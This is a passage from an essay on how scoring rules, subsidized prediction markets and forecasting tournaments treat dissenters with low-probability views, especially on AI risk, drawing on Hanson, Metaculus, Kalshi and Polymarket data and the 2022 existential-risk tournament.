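Paying every forecaster, rather than only the winner, avoids the problem. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak give each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. She can't affect the others' scores, so she maximizes the difference by maximizing her own score, and honesty is still best. On the rare occasions when a dissenter is right, this method rewards her for beating the others by a wide margin, which a first-place prize does not.

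### Judging forecasters after a disaster

After a disaster, people outside tournaments tend to ask who predicted it, but they seldom grade forecasters on every question. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give the example of economists whom the public credited with superior foresight for having predicted the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, after which a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were eventually acquitted, but the official's conviction stood.

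If people judge a forecaster only after disasters, the forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. In the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

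The effect was strongest when outcomes were hard to predict, and it disappeared when the predictable part was large enough. AI risk is surely closer to the unpredictable case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why predicting a catastrophe attracts forecasters. Nobody evaluates the forecast as long as the catastrophe hasn't happened, and if it does happen, the forecaster benefits greatly.

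The mathematics behind this also covers milder forms of the mistake. If judges multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is no longer the true credence. For a yes-or-no question where a "yes" counts *w* times as much as a "no", it becomes

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

If disasters count ten times as much as non-disasters, a dissenter who puts the probability at 10% should report 53%, and her colleagues who put it at 1% should report 9%. If only disasters count, everyone should report 100%. Someone who compiles a thinker's failed predictions and leaves out the successes is setting *w* to zero, and the best defence against such a list is to give every unlikely idea a probability of 0%. A community that regularly judged people by lists like Garfinkel's would teach them to keep quiet about unlikely ideas.

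Judges who care most about disasters can still give questions about them more weight, provided they set each question's weight before anyone knows the answer. A question about AI catastrophe might count 100 times as much as one about chip prices, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Because this multiplies both possible scores by 100, it doesn't change which forecast is best.

For quantities such as a death toll, Lerch and colleagues describe a proper rule that amounts to a Brier score for every possible threshold (such as "more than a million deaths" or "more than two million"), with extra weight on the high thresholds. Under this rule, the perfect forecaster again scored best in their simulation. They also found, apparently to their surprise, that such rules were often no better at identifying the better forecaster than a plain log score over all the data.

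Weighting questions by importance raises what the dissenter can gain, since her hypothesis would matter so much if true, but it also makes her record noisier. If one question counts as much as a hundred others put together, the average score over all 101 is about as noisy as an average over four equally weighted questions. She would again depend on one event that she expects not to happen.

A question's timing can unintentionally make the weight on a forecaster's score depend on the outcome. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any moment but "no" only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over time, so if it averaged only up to the landing, people could profit by forecasting close to 100% early and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore counts the time between an early "yes" and the planned closing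 date as zeros. Questions about AI disasters can also resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end, so a dissenter whose hypothesis proved true one year into a ten-year question would get only a tenth of the lead she might have expected.

### How Metaculus scores forecasts now

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and reports two main versions. One of them, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with a flat 50% and is positive if the forecast did better. If the dissenter gives her hypothesis 10% and it proves false, she gets +85, while a colleague who gave it 1% gets +99. If it proves true, she gets −232 and the colleague gets −564. Her Baseline scores alone would therefore show many good results and an occasional very bad one, even though the bad one is where she did best relative to her field.

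The Peer score corrects for that by comparing each forecaster with everyone else on the question, much as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed. If all the others say 1%, the dissenter loses about 10 points when her hypothesis is false and gains 230 when it is true. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero across all participants.

Metaculus requires forecasts on yes-or-no questions to be between 0.1% and 99.9%, so someone who believes 10% can say so, but a sceptic can't enter a probability of one in a million. Tournament prizes depend on the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Squaring rewards large totals more than proportionally, so someone might profit by gambling in a short tournament, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions.

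Metaculus also hides the community's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, because the community is usually more accurate than its individual members and people could do fairly well by copying it. This gives forecasters some time to make independent judgements before they can see the average, though a dissenter might still defer to what she guesses her colleagues will say.

Good Judgment Open, another public platform, compares a forecaster's Brier score with the community average. The Alignment Forum post *Scoring Rules* points out that this encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than the community. That suits a dissenter with one unusual idea, because she can answer the question she cares about and skip the rest. But she will then have answered far fewer than the hundred questions she needs.

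### Grading by agreement

None of these rules works for a question that never resolves or resolves too late. Nobody can observe whether a safety policy that governments never adopted would have prevented a disaster, and a question about human extinction by 2100 will resolve too late to score today's forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose grading forecasters on how well they predict each other. An organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into groups that don't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that forecasters who expect each other to aim for accuracy will naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

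In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar topics a few weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, measured by Brier score, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third only through a random draw. On the main measure, the Brier and reciprocal groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

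This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weak evidence about how it affects dissenters. Few participants can have thought that superforecasters were badly wrong about oil prices, whereas a dissenter on AI risk knows that her colleagues disagree with her.

Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and a prize for agreement. Her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others. In their model, everyone draws an independent and unbiased signal, so she has no reason to expect the others' answer to differ from her own estimate, and she reports what she believes. But a dissenter whose estimate is 10% and who expects the others to say 1% would report 5.5% if she gave truth and agreement equal weight, and 1% if she cared only about the prize.

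Reciprocal scoring penalizes dissent by design. If the reward depends on squared distance from the other group's median, a forecaster who reports 10% when that median is 1% loses 0.0081, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Under an ordinary Brier score, reporting 10% instead of 1% would improve her score by the same amount on average if 10% were right.

Karger and colleagues recognise versions of this problem. A forecaster might have information that the other team lacks, and would then score better by ignoring it. Their remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams help when the information is an obscure article in a foreign language, but less well when it is an argument that everyone has read and most people have rejected. They also suggest that forecasters with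 strong records have little reason to expect bias in each other. But the dissenter thinks her colleagues are wrong about this question, however good they are at others.

Their second study suggests the temptation is real but modest. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83), but their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* notes that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", because they may share a misconception.

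The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity treated accuracy in predicting other people's forecasts as one possible sign of reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, so they would have lost points under reciprocal scoring. This error is a reason to doubt their judgement of their peers, and perhaps their judgement more generally, but it is weak evidence about AI. People with unusual views may misjudge the average because they spend their time with others who share those views.

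An organiser can avoid most of the harm by asking each forecaster for both her own forecast and the forecast she expects from the others, and applying reciprocal scoring only to the second. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposes rewarding people whose explanations make their readers' forecasts more accurate, which would suit a dissenter better, at least on questions that eventually resolve. If the dissenter persuaded a colleague to move from 1% to 5%, she would earn 0.0776 if the hypothesis proved true and lose 0.0024 if it proved false. At a true probability of 10%, she would gain on average, and she would earn that credit for the quality of her argument, which is what her colleagues most need from her.

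### Asking for very small probabilities

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting their credence, but they may not have a stable credence to report. According to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament found that people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. The reader suspected that percentages lead people towards numbers between 1 and 99. An institute employee, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced tournament participants much less, because experts had mostly considered the topic before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a much smaller effect would change the risk estimates enormously.

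If the format of a question can shift an answer that much, a tenfold disagreement between a dissenter and her field could come partly from how the question was asked. This is a bigger concern at one in ten thousand than at 10% or 1%, which people can compare with familiar chances. Karger conceded in his 80,000 Hours interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

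Scoring rules give forecasters little reason to work harder on estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a one in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says one in a million. Understating the risk a thousandfold worsens her average score by only about one millionth of a point under the Brier score and less than a hundredth of a bit under the log score. The log score is far more sensitive, but she would still need to answer thousands of similar questions before the mistake reliably showed.

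In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute made better methods for low-probability forecasts one of its five research priorities. After the tournament's first questions resolved, it still listed such methods as future work.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes two suggestions besides log scoring. One is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity, such as the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. The other is to break an unlikely event into a tree of conditional steps, so that forecasters don't jump straight to a tiny number.

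The second suggestion could help the dissenter explain herself. Her 10% might come from a 50% chance that developers widely adopt a training method, a 40% chance that the method then produces models with hidden aims, and a 50% chance that those models then do great harm. Her colleagues might agree with her about the first and last steps but give the middle one 4%, and so arrive at 1%. They would then disagree only about whether the training method produces hidden aims, and researchers may be able to test that long before anyone can score a forecast of catastrophe.

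## How subsidized markets treat unlikely views

A proper scoring rule gives the dissenter's colleagues no way to answer her, and a forecaster who copies a good estimate scores as well as the person who thought of it. Hanson dealt with both problems in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score for her forecast minus the score for the one she replaced, so copying the current forecast earns nothing.

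### What the dissenter stands to win

Hanson favoured the version based on the log score. A trader who changes the forecast receives

*b* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. If *b* is $1,000, each bit by which she improves the log score earns her $693.

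Suppose the sponsor opens a market on the dissenter's hypothesis at 1%, the field's estimate, and the dissenter moves the price to 10%, her own estimate. If the hypothesis is true, she wins $1,000 × ln(0.10/0.01), or $2,303. If it is false, she loses $95 because she lowered the probability of the actual outcome from 99% to 90%. By her own estimate, she expects to gain $144.

| Trade, with *b* = $1,000 | If true | If false | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 1% |
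|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the price from 1% to 10% | +$2,303 | −$95 | +$144 | −$71 |
| Move it from 1% to 50% | +$3,912 | −$683 | −$224 | −$637 |
| Move it from 10% back to 1% | −$2,303 | +$95 | −$144 | +$71 |
| Learn the answer, then trade from 1% | +$4,605 | +$10 | +$470 | +$56 |

Her expected profit is highest if she stops at her own credence, as under any proper scoring rule. If she went on to 50%, she would expect to lose $224 instead of gaining $144.

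Traders can use such a market without thinking about scores. A program called an automated market maker sells coupons that pay $1 if the hypothesis is true and others that pay $1 if it is false. If *y* and *n* are the numbers of each kind it has sold, its cost function is

*C* = *b* ln[exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)]

and a trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. To open at 1%, the sponsor starts the count with 4,595 more "false" coupons than "true" ones. The dissenter then gets 2,398 "true" coupons for her $95. The first costs her 1 cent, the last costs 10 cents, and the average is just under 4 cents. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, worked out the formulas for each kind of trade and used them to run many markets at Microsoft.

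A colleague who still believes 1% can push the price back down. He risks $2,303 to win $95 and expects to gain $71. The sponsor then owes nothing on balance, and the two have in effect bet against each other at about 4 cents on the dollar without negotiating. She can push the price up again and he can push it back down, much as Hanson imagined for Wegener. If each had $10,000 to risk, she could afford 104 of these moves and he could afford four.

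But her colleagues may have more money between them than she does. If one of them trades last, an onlooker sees a price of 1% and no sign that anyone disagreed. The market pays her if she turns out to be right, but until then it doesn't show her 10% estimate, whereas a forecasting site with named forecasts would.

### What the sponsor pays

The sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the closing price, however many people trade, because the payments between successive traders cancel out. When a market opens at 1%, the sponsor can lose up to $4,605 if the hypothesis is true and traders push the price close to 100%, but only about $10 if the hypothesis is false. When a market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose up to $693 either way.

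Opening a market on a long shot at 50% usually wastes the sponsor's money. The first trader who shares the field's view can move the price from 50% to 1% and expect to make $637 without telling the sponsor anything new. Hanson showed that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening at its own credence. A sponsor whose credence is 1% would then expect to lose at most $56. It could therefore run twelve markets on hypotheses like the dissenter's for the expected cost of one that opens at 50%, as long as it could pay the larger sum if one of them came true. Berg and Proebsting saw some advantage in equal opening prices, which are simpler and reward people for trading early.

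They found it harder to choose *b*. If it is too low, any trade moves the price sharply, and if it is too high, traders get frustrated because the price hardly moves. If the sponsor had set *b* at $10,000, the dissenter's $95 would have moved the price only from 1% to 1.9%. Their rule of thumb is to decide how large a bet it should take to move the price to, say, 99%, and calculate *b* from that.

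### Paying for research

Hanson wanted subsidies to pay people for finding things out as well as for stating opinions. Suppose a study would settle whether the dissenter's hypothesis is true, and she can trade on the result before anyone else knows it. If the study confirms the hypothesis, she can make up to $4,605 by buying until the price nears 100%. If the study refutes it, she can make only $10, because the price was already close to zero. If she gives the hypothesis a 10% chance before the study, she expects to make about $470, while a researcher who gives it a 1% chance expects about $56 from the same study.

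The market offers over eight times as much to the person who takes the hypothesis seriously, and the sponsor doesn't have to decide who is right. This is an advantage over a grant committee whose members all put its probability at 1%. However, the incentive to do the study is about $325 rather than $470, because the dissenter could expect $144 just by betting on her hunch.

The study in the earlier example used 50 units, so at $1,000 per unit it costs $50,000. For her to gain as much from doing the study as from betting without it, *b* would have to be about $154,000. The sponsor would then risk losing $708,000. If the field's 1% estimate is right, the sponsor should expect to pay only about $8,600, far less than a $50,000 grant. If her 10% estimate is right, the average cost is about $72,000, but the sponsor also learns something important.

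The researcher fares worse. If her estimate is right, nine times out of ten she spends $50,000 and gets back about $1,500. A large laboratory with many such projects could absorb that loss, or an investor could buy a share of her possible winnings. But a grant is much better for a postdoc with one idea, who couldn't absorb the loss, even if the market has the higher expected value.

### The neutrino laboratory

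Hanson described this way of funding research in 1990, with an invented story about the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. A foundation that wants to know the mass spends millions subsidizing markets on the question instead of choosing a researcher. Soon the price implies a 5% chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts. Gung Ho Labs estimates that it could find out with two researchers, three years and about $300,000.

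The laboratory does the experiment and keeps the result secret. By then the price has slipped to 4%, but the experiment puts the chance of a high mass at no more than 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%, and only then publishes its result and tries to convince others. A few months later the price has dropped to 0.7%, and the laboratory begins to sell. It makes $400,000, which covers the research and leaves $100,000. Had it failed to convince people, it would have had to sell at a loss or wait for the final verdict.

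In this story, the laboratory disproves the long shot, and profiting from disproof takes a lot of capital. A coupon against a high mass cost about 97 cents and later sold for about 99.3 cents, so a profit of $400,000 would have required roughly 16 million coupons and more than $15 million. If the experiment had found a high mass instead, about $21,000 spent on coupons at 5 cents each would have made the same profit once the price approached a dollar. Researchers who can confirm an unlikely danger therefore need much less capital to profit than those who can rule it out. Decision-makers may need evidence against a danger just as much as evidence for it, especially if they are spending heavily on one that isn't real.

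### Thicke's criticisms

The philosopher Mike Thicke has argued that prediction markets for science work poorly over long horizons, would distort the questions scientists ask, and could harm scientific institutions. Hanson had already answered versions of all three criticisms in *Could Gambling Save Science*.

Long horizons discourage betting because traders could be earning money elsewhere. Suppose the dissenter and a colleague hold opposite sides of a $1 coupon. She values her side at 10 cents and he values his at 99 cents, so together they expect $1.09 for every dollar they put in. If both could earn 4% a year on other investments, no price would suit them both once the question took more than about two years and two months to resolve.

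Over ten years, prices become nearly useless as a measure of what traders believe. At the same 4% a year, the dissenter would pay no more than 6.8 cents for a coupon she thinks has a 10% chance of paying a dollar. Her colleague, who thinks the chance is 1%, would bet against it only above 33 cents. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents for years, although both of them think that is far too high. A subsidy helps her buy without him on the other side of the trade, but she would still pay no more than 6.8 cents.

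Hanson proposed that people stake shares instead of cash, so that the winner also collects whatever the shares earned. This removes most of the cost of waiting. He also pointed out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time. He estimated that the price of a ten-year question starting at 50% would swing about as much each day as a stock price, which would attract some stock traders. A long shot is less attractive to them because its price may hardly move until the evidence changes. Hanson expected thick markets on only a few very basic questions lasting decades, with help from sponsors.

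Thicke's worry about distorted questions applies to AI risk. Traders need a claim that somebody can judge, so a researcher who wants market funding may replace "Do capable models hide their aims?" with "Will a major developer report a case by 2028?" Hanson anticipated this objection. He argued that every way of rewarding research needs some arbiter of quality, and that subjects which are hard to bet on are also hard for peer reviewers to judge. Students already avoid asking whether the universe is infinite and write their theses on smaller questions. Hanson also suggested adding "too vague to judge" as a possible verdict, so that people could bet on the other answers conditional on the question being resolved.

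In later work, Hanson offers a better reply, which is to let people bet on individual steps of an argument. The dissenter and her colleagues disagree about only one step of her argument. She thinks that a training method, if widely adopted, has a 40% chance of producing hidden aims, and they put the chance at 4%. Hanson proved that with the log rule, a bet on event A given event B doesn't change the market's probability of B. The dissenter can therefore bet on hidden aims given adoption without taking a position on adoption.

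If *b* is $1,000 and she raises the middle step from 4% to 40%, she wins $2,303 if developers adopt the method and it produces hidden aims, and loses $470 if they adopt it and it doesn't. If nobody adopts it, she gets her money back. By her own estimates, including a 50% chance of adoption, her expected gain is $320, more than twice what she could expect from betting on the whole chain, and she may be paid years earlier. The sponsor's maximum expected cost is no higher for a market on all combinations of a set of events than for separate markets on each event, but keeping the prices consistent can take an impractical amount of computing.

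*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes two attempts at such markets, both funded by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. DAGGRE covered foreign events from 2011 to 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and 300 users a month. SciCast was to cover science and technology, with about ten times as many claims and users. DAGGRE paid its users, but not for performance, and SciCast was to pay them nothing, so neither design could show whether the prospect of trading profits would lead anyone to do research.

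The neutrino story shows how betting markets could harm scientific institutions, because Gung Ho Labs earns its money by hiding a result until it has traded on it. Scientists depend on each other's unpublished findings, and a field full of such laboratories would be a less friendly place to work. Hanson answered that laboratories could keep peer review, tenure and fixed salaries internally, and that journals would continue alongside the markets. He added that traders would want to publicize a result as soon as they had bet on it. He admitted that people whose findings had unclear implications might withhold them, but thought journals already create a similar temptation, since a researcher can't publish an insight that doesn't connect to anything popular.

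With an automated market maker, the final delay could be only minutes. The three years of partial results are a bigger problem, since a team that began to see signs of deception in a widely used model would lose money by warning people early. Hanson also worried little about insider trading, because "nature has no insiders or employees", or about sabotage, because people can't change basic facts of nature. Neither reason applies to AI, because companies build the systems, their staff know things that outsiders don't, and somebody who held coupons on an AI accident might be able to cause one. Thicke's objection is stronger for AI than for particle physics.

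### How exchanges price long shots

People who bet on unlikely outcomes tend to get worse returns than people who bet on likely ones. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and they have known about it at racetracks since the 1940s. Hanson mentioned it in 1990 when he considered whether a public consensus would stifle creativity, since it means betting odds overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes.

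Unlikely outcomes are heavily overpriced on Kalshi. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, excluding those with less than $1,000 of trading. On average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Big markets were not noticeably better priced than small ones. The bias may have weakened by 2025.

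Polymarket's record is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, but the margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss was 6.3% when every market counted equally, and long shots made a 4.1% profit when related markets were grouped into events and every event counted equally. Events with many separate markets and events that attracted the most long-shot money had the worst returns.

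These percentage losses exaggerate how wrong the prices are, because they divide a small error by a small price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40%, but the price is only two percentage points too high. The 19.3% loss on Polymarket came from contracts that cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid off about 1% of the time. An error that small matters a lot to a gambler, but it hardly affects a funder who wants to know whether the dissenter's 10% or the field's 1% is closer.

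If anything, real markets make unlikely views look slightly more plausible than they are. Someone who buys long shots indiscriminately will therefore tend to lose money, but the average return on cheap contracts is weak evidence about one hypothesis that a researcher has studied for years.

Betting against a long shot takes a lot of money. The dissenter's colleague had to risk 24 times as much as she did to undo her trade. But this may not be why long shots stay overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the losses were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets traders use the same collateral for several bets. The losses also appeared at every level of experience and in markets without reported fees. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced Kalshi's pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

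Fees add a little to the problem. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 7 cents × *P* × (1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. That comes to 6.3% of the stake on a 10-cent contract and 0.7% on a 90-cent one. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees alone produce a form of favourite-longshot bias in returns, even if prices are otherwise accurate. But the fee on a 4-cent contract is only about a quarter of a cent, which wouldn't stop the dissenter from buying one she values at 10 cents.

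Kalshi's price scale could keep a contrarian from betting on a very unlikely claim. Traders there can use only whole cents from 1 to 99, so nobody can bet that a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true is underpriced at 0.1%, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

### One trader, or no survivors

Most markets on obscure questions attract few traders, so a dissenter on an ordinary exchange can wait indefinitely for someone to accept an offer. Hanson designed his rule for this case. Hanson (2003) explained in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule works as a plain scoring rule when there is hardly anyone to trade with and as an automated market maker when there are many traders.

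She can always trade, but a price that she alone has set reflects only her opinion. An onlooker who sees 10% can't tell whether it came from a whole field or from one person who spent $95. A sponsor could publish the number of traders next to the price. It could also raise *b* so that moving the price costs more, though this would increase the sponsor's maximum loss.

A subsidy doesn't help a market on an outcome that would leave nobody to collect the winnings. Suppose everyone privately gives human extinction a 10% chance, and a market on it opens at 10%. A coupon that pays out only after extinction is worthless to its owner, while the opposite coupon pays a dollar in every future in which anyone can spend it. Traders who care about money will sell the extinction coupon at any price above zero, so its price will fall towards zero whatever they believe. A low price on extinction is therefore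 not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Prepaid bets avoid this problem by giving the pessimist money in advance, which a market maker that pays after resolution can't do.

Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the same problem, so the dissenter would do better with a market on the middle step of her argument, that the training method produces hidden aims. If it does, she can collect her winnings while there is still time to do something about it.

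### Markets on AI in 2026

Users of Manifold, a play-money site, have opened markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity. Whoever opens a question provides the subsidy. Play money makes it cheap to ask about anything, but it also encourages the competition for rank that distorts forecasting contests. At Microsoft, Berg and Proebsting countered this by converting play money into raffle tickets, though traders were annoyed when someone with a small balance won.

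Real-money exchanges don't have a sponsor in Hanson's sense. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders bet with one another. Polymarket rewards some of them for leaving offers open, which makes trading easier, but not for improving the forecast. A foundation could supply the missing subsidy by programming an account to post offers according to Hanson's formula. The foundation would deliberately lose money to well-informed traders as payment for improving the forecast.

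Polymarket's technology category is the closest thing to a record of how real money prices AI questions, though it mixes them with the rest of the industry. It took in $260 million up to March 2026, only 1.1% of the spending that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed. Long shots there lost about 20%, whether averaged over markets or over dollars, although the dollar-weighted estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. On Kalshi, the median contract in the Bürgi data had $8,982 staked on it, counting both sides, so a dissenter who won all of it would still not recover the cost of a $50,000 study.

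The law is much more permissive than it was in 1990, when Hanson believed that bets on science were legal only in Britain. Kalshi has had a federal licence since November 2020. On December 4, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, approved a rule on event contracts. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, and that it came a day after the agency proposed strict limits on advertising to the public. No one knows yet how regulators would apply that test to a contract on an AI disaster. They might see such a contract as a useful warning or as a way to profit from mass death.

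The federal government and the states also dispute who has the power to decide. The CFTC claims "exclusive jurisdiction" over these markets (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). It has sued nine states to stop them from regulating Kalshi, Polymarket and similar exchanges (CBS News, *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*). In October, ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026) reported that states, the National Football League and others were urging the Supreme Court to review contracts on sports. After the CFTC approved its rule, a Kalshi lawyer argued that the rule made a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit moot (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*).

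AI questions are peripheral to this dispute, but it could still harm them. If Kalshi loses over sports, which dominate its trading, it would also lose most of the income that lets it keep small markets open. A sponsor who opened a ten-year market on AI risk today would therefore also be taking the risk that the exchange might not keep it open that long.

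## Whether forecasting records show who is right about AI risk

Nobody can yet grade the dissenter on the hypothesis she cares about, so people deciding whether to trust her may look at how well she forecasts other things. This assumes that someone who does well on questions that resolve within a year or two will also judge long shots well. The best evidence for or against this assumption comes from a large 2022 tournament, which so far suggests that a short-term record reveals very little about whose view of AI risk is right.

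### How to build a good record by saying no

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes several people who add nothing because they always give the same answer. A security guard stops checking noises because they are almost always the wind, which makes him right 99.9% of the time but useless as a guard. A futurist predicts that each supposedly great invention will change nothing, and his predictions are more accurate than those of rivals who sometimes fall for hype.

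Alexander also imagines a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists watch for faint signs in the lava and sometimes raise the alarm. Their rivals secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the rivals until nobody at court is watching the lava.

This can easily happen to volcanologists whose warnings are accurate. Suppose the signs appear in one year out of a hundred and come before every eruption. An eruption then follows them 10% of the time, so an honest volcanologist should say 10% whenever she sees them. If she and her successors give five such warnings, there is a 59% chance that no eruption follows any of them. The rock's followers will then have a perfect record, while the volcanologists will appear to have raised five false alarms. Their warnings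 were still worth acting on as long as the precautions cost less than a tenth of the damage from an eruption.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist who gives every change a probability near zero would lose if people kept score, because he would do terribly when one finally happened. Mowshowitz is right about the log score, but the Brier score penalises such a miss much less. If one of a hundred unlikely events happens, a forecaster who gave them all 0% has an average Brier penalty of 0.0100, and one who gave them all 1% has 0.0099. Even under the log score, a sceptic can protect himself by giving everything 1% without looking into any of it.

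Mowshowitz thought a good superforecaster would keep the futurist's rock on the desk as a reminder not to get carried away, which seems sensible. Alexander worried more that people would mistake experts who follow the rock for independent sources. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several such experts agree, even though they have only applied the same rule.

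Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, saw signs of this among other superforecasters. Many of them suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Caplan had the same suspicion when he made his bet about exams. A long history of hype is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but a hundred forecasters who all rely on that history provide little more evidence than one.

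### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast well over short periods hold particular views about long-term risks. According to a summary Williams co-wrote for the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

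*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts on AI put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts barely converged after months of argument.

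The experts were not representative of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about extreme risks. The format may also have made persuasion difficult. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that most teammates used anonymous usernames.

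38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to a short summary from the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that occurred. Three of these were scores on standard tests of language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
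| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these four results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they may amount to a single piece of evidence.

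The experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 for superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

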